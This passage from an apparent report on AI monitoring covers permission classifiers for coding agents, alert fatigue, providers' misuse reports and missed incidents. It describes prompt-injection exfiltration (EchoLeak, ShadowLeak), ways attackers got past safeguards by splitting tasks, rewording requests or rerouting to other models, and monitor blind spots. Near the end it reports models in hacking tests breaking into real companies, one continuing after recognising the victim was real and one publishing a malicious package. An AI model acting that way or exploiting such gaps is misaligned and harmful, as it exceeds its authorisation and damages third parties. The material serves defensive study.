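By the same logic, the 78% would be a fair estimate of self-assessment's recall if the stronger classifier's flags were all correct and the two monitors made independent mistakes, but two language models' mistakes probably aren't independent. A better second detector would find cases in a completely different way, such as through complaints from victims or tips from other companies. If monitoring had already flagged half of the Claude accounts in a batch of fraud complaints, that would be decent evidence that its recall is 50% for fraud that people notice and report.

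## Effects on the work of security staff and users

A monitor saves work when it does a check that people used to do, but it creates work when somebody has to read its flags. Programmers who use coding agents are interrupted less, because monitors now answer many of the agents' permission requests. Security staff already had more alerts than they could read before AI monitors added more, and vendors now sell AI tools to sort the alerts.

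### Permission requests

A coding agent writes and runs programs on its user's computer, so a bad command can delete files or publish a password. The usual safeguard was to ask the user before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

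Careful users could also have produced this approval rate, since they would approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they could object when they were paying attention. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

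OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits nearly anything. One person's settings always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself in "yolo" mode, which requires no approvals.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the approval request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

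### Auto mode and Auto-review

Claude Code's auto mode sends most of these decisions to a classifier. File reads and edits to files inside the project need no check. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the classifier, a language model, first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before making a final decision.

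The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe checks for such instructions in what the agent reads. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

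OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. With Auto-review, a second agent decides whether an action may go outside it. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer does get tool outputs. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
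- Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of the 7 cases, and stopped to ask the user in 3.

Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user can still overrule a denial with a command that allows one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

The reviewer approved about 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users did. The reviewer's value depends on whether the roughly 1% it did not approve are the dangerous ones.

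### Who misses more?

Anthropic tested this on 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
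|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Asking the person as well would have caught only six more commands. People caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers published three months after Anthropic's results, proposes the same decline as a hypothesis.

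The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. The commands were obviously dangerous, which probably helped the classifier. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. At the rates in this test, a typical user would let through about 17 of the 20, and auto mode about 2. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so it would also block about 40 harmless actions here, each usually requiring one retry.

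In the earlier tests, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of these cases were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so the sample over-represents actions that people notice.

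In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

OpenAI reports that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections aimed at running hostile code or sending data out. The rate for injections falls to 90.2% when the test includes attempts to delete or tamper with data, though OpenAI considers many of those misses too minor to matter.

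Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired, compared the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review reduced the attackers' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is clearer evidence that a reviewer helps.

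Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation. Willison doubts that any classifier could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running tests.

Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence for a causal effect, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on how risky the work was.

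By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### When the request is vague

Independent researchers have found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17% on requests that don't spell out their limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project instead of running commands. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the different workload and don't consider the two results contradictory.

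In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the permission checker approves.

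Of 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. A user who knew the rule might have stopped them, but the checker had no access to it. Stronger models from the same companies didn't improve Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's apparent improvement with a stronger model came only from that model's refusal to give any second-stage verdicts, because the software treats a refusal as a block.

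Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and ran the checkers again on the same actions:

| Checker | Excessive actions approved: before | After | Permitted actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the full tasks with these sentences, they proposed no excessive actions in any of 384 runs. The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so ordinary users, who will forget some rules, should expect a smaller improvement. Still, a sentence written at the start can apparently replace many later approvals.

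In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve each action, another had to approve only those that a model passed to them, and a third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

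The rule-writers mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed every action themselves and 53.9% for those helped by the model. But participants may have wanted some of these actions, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

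The model reduced the number of approvals from 18 to 10, but the average total time spent on them fell only from 142 seconds to 120. Each remaining decision took about 12 seconds instead of 8, probably because the model had removed the easy ones. The model referred all seven unauthorised actions to a person, so every one that went ahead in that group did so because a person approved it.

Asking people to make more decisions can make them less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. The catch rates from Anthropic's test, 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that, give a rough example. Suppose there are 10 dangerous actions. If a monitor sends the user 50 requests that include 8 of them, the user stops 1.4 on average. If it sends 500 requests that include all 10, evenly spread, the user stops about 0.6.

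### Alert overload

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches for signs of attack and investigates alerts. The studies below cover these teams' work with alerts in general, such as those for malware and suspicious logins, not flags from AI monitors. However, some AI monitors now send their flags to these teams.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and 2 disagreed. The interviews suggested that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool had correctly detected something the organisation had a good reason to allow. For instance, a tool may correctly flag an outdated version of Java that the company needs for an old program.

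AI monitors have the same problem. A classifier can correctly identify attack code written by a hired penetration tester, but only someone who knows about the contract can close the case, so better classifiers will not remove all the manual work. The interviewees also complained about alerts that lacked an explanation or enough context, and said checking alarms was tedious and eventually made people stop reacting to them.

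Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million network alerts from one security operations centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day, and had records of 11 successful attacks from the same period. No team can read that many alerts, so analysts take shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, lists suppressing whole types of alert and skimming by severity among these shortcuts, and warns that skilled attackers can exploit the gaps they leave.

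### Flags in hours

The earlier example of a million conversations gives a rough idea of what AI monitors could add. With a single stage, the monitor raised 10,089 flags, and with a second stage, 286 remained. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them takes:

| | Flags | Hours | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 10,089 | 841 | 105 |
| Two stages | 286 | 24 | 3 |

If the million conversations arrive in one day, the provider needs about 105 reviewers with the first design and 3 with the second. The second stage saves 817 hours of review but misses 4.5 more harmful conversations on average. Tired reviewers in the first design would probably miss at least that many themselves while reading 10,000 mostly false flags.

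Priority scores, such as those that Claude's self-assessment produces, let reviewers start with the most urgent cases. The scores don't shorten the list, so review takes fewer hours only if someone decides to leave the lowest-priority cases unread.

### AI help with triage

Most of the evidence on AI-assisted triage, the first sorting of alerts, comes from Microsoft, which sells tools for it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested one such tool on 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts worked alone, some saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and some received their emails in an order set by the agent without knowing that AI was involved.

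With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that analysts read only the emails the agent labels malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the original sample. The gain was 3.1 times when 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right, it caught 80% of malicious emails, and the queue contained more malicious emails. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from skipping the other emails, and the agent's reasons helped much less.

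Bono also planted wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would notice them. When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. When it labeled a harmless email malicious, they were wrong 54% of the time, not reliably worse than the 48% for those working alone. The analysts still investigated emails the agent flagged, but they trusted its "not malicious" verdicts too much. This trust was partly reasonable, since Bono had told them that 95% of those verdicts were right.

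Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the emails that the agent classifies as harmless, and Microsoft's product closes those automatically. Whether that is wise depends on how many of them are attacks. If 100 of 845 reported emails were malicious, which is close to the rate in Microsoft's sample, an agent with 80% precision and recall would flag 100 emails and leave 745, including 20 attacks. Analysts reading those 745 would find about 11 of the 20 attacks if they saw the agent's verdicts and about 17 if they didn't. Either way, the reading would take about 62 hours at five minutes per email.

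Most organisations would reasonably skip that, but reading a random tenth of the closed emails, with the agent's verdicts hidden, would take about six hours and give some warning if the agent started missing more.

Evidence from daily work is harder to interpret. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, using 95,522 incidents. By the third month, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster than expected, which would take about 17 minutes off their earlier average of 58. This result was only just statistically significant, and the first two months showed no significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that an organisation that bought Copilot may have hired more analysts at the same time.

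Closing an incident faster helps only if it was right to close it. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found that adopters were less likely to reopen incidents. This is mildly reassuring, but an incident closed by mistake stays closed if nobody notices the mistake.

Outside Microsoft, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a university's security centre. The researchers built the tool and worked there as analysts. Use was voluntary, and a few people accounted for most of it, so the study can't show how much the tool would help a typical team. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern for the 25 security practitioners studied in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

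### When the customer gets the flags

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software sends its findings to the customer, whose staff review them. They are well placed to recognise benign triggers, because they know who is on holiday and who has permission to attack the test servers. But a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so they first have to find the right transcripts in their own storage. If ten cases arrive in a month and each takes two hours, the reviews take half a working week. A large bank could easily handle this, but a small software company may have no security staff to do it.

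Many companies also pay a contractor to watch their alerts. Five of the seven centres that Alahmadi and colleagues studied worked for other organisations. A flag might go from the provider to the customer and then to the contractor, who may have to ask the customer what the employee was doing. Alerts can get lost in these handovers. Before the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a security centre in Bangalore noticed an alarm about the malware and passed it to the centre in Minneapolis, which did not act on it.

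## What providers report about misuse they caught

When a provider's staff act on a flag, the provider may include the case in a threat report, which describes people it caught misusing its models. Doctors call this kind of evidence a case series. A doctor who describes twelve patients with a strange rash can show that the rash exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is or whether an ointment helped, since the rash might have cleared up anyway.

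### Where the cases come from

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to illicit distillation. The company chose its "most notable and novel" cases and warns that they aren't typical. Nine of them are influence operations, which use fake news sites, fake accounts or disguised state media to sway opinion. Anthropic states how it found each one:

| How Anthropic found the operation | Operations |
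|---|---|
| "Internal detections" | 2 |
| Its own investigations | 5 |
| Tips from outside | 2 |

"Internal detections" probably means automated monitoring. The investigations are harder to categorize, because an analyst may start from a classifier's flag or from a newspaper article. So monitoring may have led to between two and seven of these nine cases. One of the two tips came from OpenAI, which had noticed suspicious activity in Kenya on its own platform.

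Anthropic reports that it "disrupted" every operation, but the outcomes were very different. It caught one company in the pilot stage of a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no sign that the later stages had reached real targets. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The ban stopped the consultant's design work, but the system kept working because it runs on local computers with a local model.

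In its weapons cases, Anthropic defines disruption as banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". That last claim seems too strong for a group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software. Before the ban, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

### 832 banned accounts

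*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest collection of cases, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find the accounts, but the study doesn't break down their contributions. Anthropic banned more accounts than this in the same period, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to analyse.

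They summarized each account's activity, identified the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. This gave 13,873 observed actions covering 482 techniques. The most common use was writing malware, which 560 of the accounts did.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the actor seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still score above zero. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

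The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers also shifted towards work inside networks they had already entered, such as listing a victim's user accounts. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the scores even if attackers behaved the same way.

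### Why counting techniques doesn't work

Among the accounts in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the number of techniques an attacker used was a weak indicator of risk, although security teams have often judged attackers by it. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk. The number also varied little with skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled actors and about 20 for the most skilled.

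The highest-scoring actor was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. It scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones.

GTG-1002 stood out for the software it built around the model. It connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools so Claude could run a scan, read the results, choose the next step and carry on without waiting for a person. The catalogue has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so counting entries can't reveal it.

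An alarm that goes off when an account reaches 30 techniques would catch GTG-1002, but only after the group had used all 30, and it would also go off for many less dangerous accounts. The type of technique is more informative than the number. The strongest single marker was lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But a rule based on lateral movement alone would miss the other 778 accounts, and Guru and colleagues expect such techniques to become too common to single out any account.

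Anthropic is therefore extending its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques associated with high scores. It is also developing signals for long sequences of steps that agents carry out on their own. These signals will probably have to be combined with evidence of an attack, because legitimate coding agents also work for hours unattended. The study can't show how often such rules would flag innocent users, because it includes no innocent accounts.

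### The espionage campaign of 2025

GTG-1002's campaign is the best-known case in these reports. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Not given | The group starts using Claude against its targets |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects the campaign |
| The next ten days | Staff work out its extent, ban accounts as they find them, and notify victims and authorities |
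| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its report |

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

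Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", which suggests that patterns across many requests revealed the group when individual requests had not. The company doesn't name the system that flagged the activity. Analysts then used Claude to go through the data and worked out who was behind the accounts and which organisations were affected.

By then the group had broken into a handful of targets, stolen credentials and copied data. It also seems to have passed its access on to other teams. Banning the accounts couldn't undo any of that, but warning the victims gave them a chance to shut the intruders out. Factors other than monitoring also limited the damage. For example, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

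Without a start date, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how long the campaign went unnoticed, which is probably the most useful number for judging the monitoring. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database, so a monitor that took a day to notice the pattern would have been too late to stop either.

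Anthropic afterwards improved its cyber classifiers and began building prototypes of systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### A grant application, a radio station and a copying campaign

Three cases from the September 2026 report show how differently the work can divide between software and people.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic's staff to investigate, even though the classifier seemed to have blocked every related exchange.

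The analysts found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent traffic through computers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit papers that described the changes to the virus as reducing its functions.

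The classifier caught the original request, and people found everything else. The ban slowed the operator only briefly, and the later editing suggests that rewording the work got it past the safeguards.

In the second case, All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about an influence operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user there was using Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner group had founded. Anthropic's analysts confirmed the tip and linked the user to an organisation under Russian foreign intelligence.

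The station was already broadcasting this material every day. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Claude had refused the most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. But a refusal does not by itself alert anyone, and Anthropic built automated detection for this kind of operation only after the tip.

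The third case is the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is at most about 860 per account on average, so no single account needed to stand out.

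Anthropic doesn't say how it first detected this campaign. It generally uses software to look for account data typical of proxy services, which resell access to Claude, and classifiers to look for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Staff then try to trace the accounts to one organisation so they can act against all of them together. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

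The monitoring may have limited the copying, but Alibaba seems to have got much of what it wanted. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can considerably improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and it says the material had already gone into three versions of Qwen.

### False fronts on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran, that hid behind apparently independent people or organisations.

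The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted.

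The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them making campaign material at all. A classifier trained to detect propaganda might well have missed a memo about last month's results, but these memos helped investigators find campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). The operators may have exaggerated their success, since they were writing to their bosses.

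The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or shared. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation had been placing them for more than a year when OpenAI exposed it.

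Published reports on the two cases describe what OpenAI's investigators learned, but not whether a monitor, an analyst or a tip led them to the accounts. The reports are therefore good evidence that investigators can use chat records to uncover an operation, but weak evidence about automated detection.

A provider also sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own models. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that most of the articles on the institute's website were copied from other people's work, not generated by OpenAI's models. Publishing cases can help providers connect the parts of an operation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes using a report by Anthropic to link one operation to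 an actor OpenAI had already banned.

### What a rising count means

Threat reports leave out every case that the provider failed to detect, so even a provider with very poor monitoring could publish a report in which it detected every case. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, Stiefel, who works on biological policy there, finds it most encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts described in its report, but those detections don't show how many attempts it missed. Stiefel's argument that the report proves people are trying to misuse AI is stronger, because a few real cases are enough to prove that.

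Providers also choose which cases to publish, and their own interests may lead them to prefer cases that make them look vigilant or their rivals look dishonest. Anthropic was planning to list its shares on the stock market when it released the September report, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. One of the two operations in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had targeted OpenAI itself. However, Anthropic includes some embarrassing details, such as the operator who returned within days and a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied "across many sessions without intervention". These admissions make the individual accounts more believable, though the published cases may still be unrepresentative.

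Better detection can make misuse appear to grow. Suppose that 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of a year, and that the provider improves its detection of the higher-risk ones (the numbers are invented):

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers caught | 200 | 200 |
| Higher-risk attackers caught | 100 | 255 |
| Total caught | 300 | 455 |
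| Higher-risk share | 33% | 56% |

In this example, the number of banned accounts rises by half and the higher-risk share rises exactly as it did in the study of 832 accounts, even though the attackers haven't changed. The real rise probably isn't entirely an artefact of this kind, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much of it is.

The distillation figures have the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported over 16 million exchanges by three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September report gives figures for five laboratories that add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times as many. Most of the increase comes from Alibaba, which wasn't on the February list. Alibaba may have started later, or Anthropic may not yet have traced its accounts. The two reports also cover different periods,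 and Anthropic strengthened its distillation classifiers between them.

A provider can learn more by choosing a group of users first and then looking at everything they did, because this includes the harmless work that a collection of notable cases leaves out. Anthropic recently did something similar for biology, searching 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This method still misses users whose connection to such an institution Anthropic hasn't discovered.

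A provider could check whether misuse is growing by running its old classifiers alongside the new ones on the same traffic. If the old classifiers still led to 300 bans in the second half of the invented year, while the new ones led to 455, the extra 155 would be the result of better detection. A flat count from the old classifiers wouldn't prove that misuse was steady, though, because attackers may have learned to evade them.

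## Incidents that were missed, found late or not acted on

Threat reports describe what providers caught. Failures come to light in other ways, such as through outside researchers, lawsuits or a company's review of its own records. To prevent harm, a monitor has to receive the relevant activity and flag it in time, and somebody has to act on the flag. In each case below, the process failed at a different point. Like the cases in threat reports, these show what can happen but not how often it does.

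### An email that the detector let through

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. In 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from its users by sending them an email containing instructions that Copilot would follow. Copilot would retrieve private material unrelated to the email and put it into a web request that the attacker could read. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions did not block the email.

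The flaw became known as EchoLeak. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers.

*EchoLeak* (2025) calls its attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but only in the sense that it worked on a product in commercial use. The researchers ran it under controlled conditions. The attack shows that a deployed detector can miss a serious injection, but not how often, because a detector with either 99% or 20% recall could miss a single attack.

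"No known attacks" is also weaker evidence when an attack might leave no trace where the victim would look. ShadowLeak, a related flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's web address. The data would leave from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, after researchers reported it in June, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims. But an employer that wanted to check would have had to rely on OpenAI's records.

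### Break-ins that took months to find

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the exercises for Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models weren't supposed to have internet access, but they did because of a configuration error.

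The UK's AISI had a similar incident in its own tests, where it had allowed internet access on purpose. The delays were very different:

| Tester and model | Break-in or attempt | Discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Staff were gathering transcripts for an outside review |
| Anthropic, three other models | April or later | July 24 | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
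| Google, Gemini | May | By late July | Irregular notified the developers |
| AISI, mostly Mythos 5 | July 25–28 | July 28 | An alert from network monitoring |

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic started reviewing its own tests two days later. It found three incidents the next day and told Irregular and the victims on July 27, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. So Google may well have learned about its May incidents because OpenAI disclosed its own.

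In the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and several hundred rows of data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, including one at a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

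The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything, but PyPI's automated security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour. They could do this without evidence that an AI model had written it.

Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real, and reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. In the statements Sabin quotes, neither Google nor Irregular says whether a monitor was running.

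Meta confirmed its incident on August 5, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked the company for a time-stamped timeline, including when and how it first detected the activity. Without that timeline, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's own monitoring worked.

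### Would a monitor have caught them?

Anthropic had switched off its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring for these tests because those safeguards would have interfered with measuring what the models could do. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

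Random sampling is a poor way to find rare incidents. Three of Anthropic's four incidents each happened in a single run, so a random 10% sample would have had a 10% chance of including each one. The Opus 4.7 incident took place over four runs, so the chance of sampling at least one of them was 34%. Even then, the reviewing software would have had to detect the problem. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

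Anthropic later replayed the first three incidents through several monitors that it uses elsewhere:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers, turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, actions flagged | about 1% | about 50% | enough to flag the incident |

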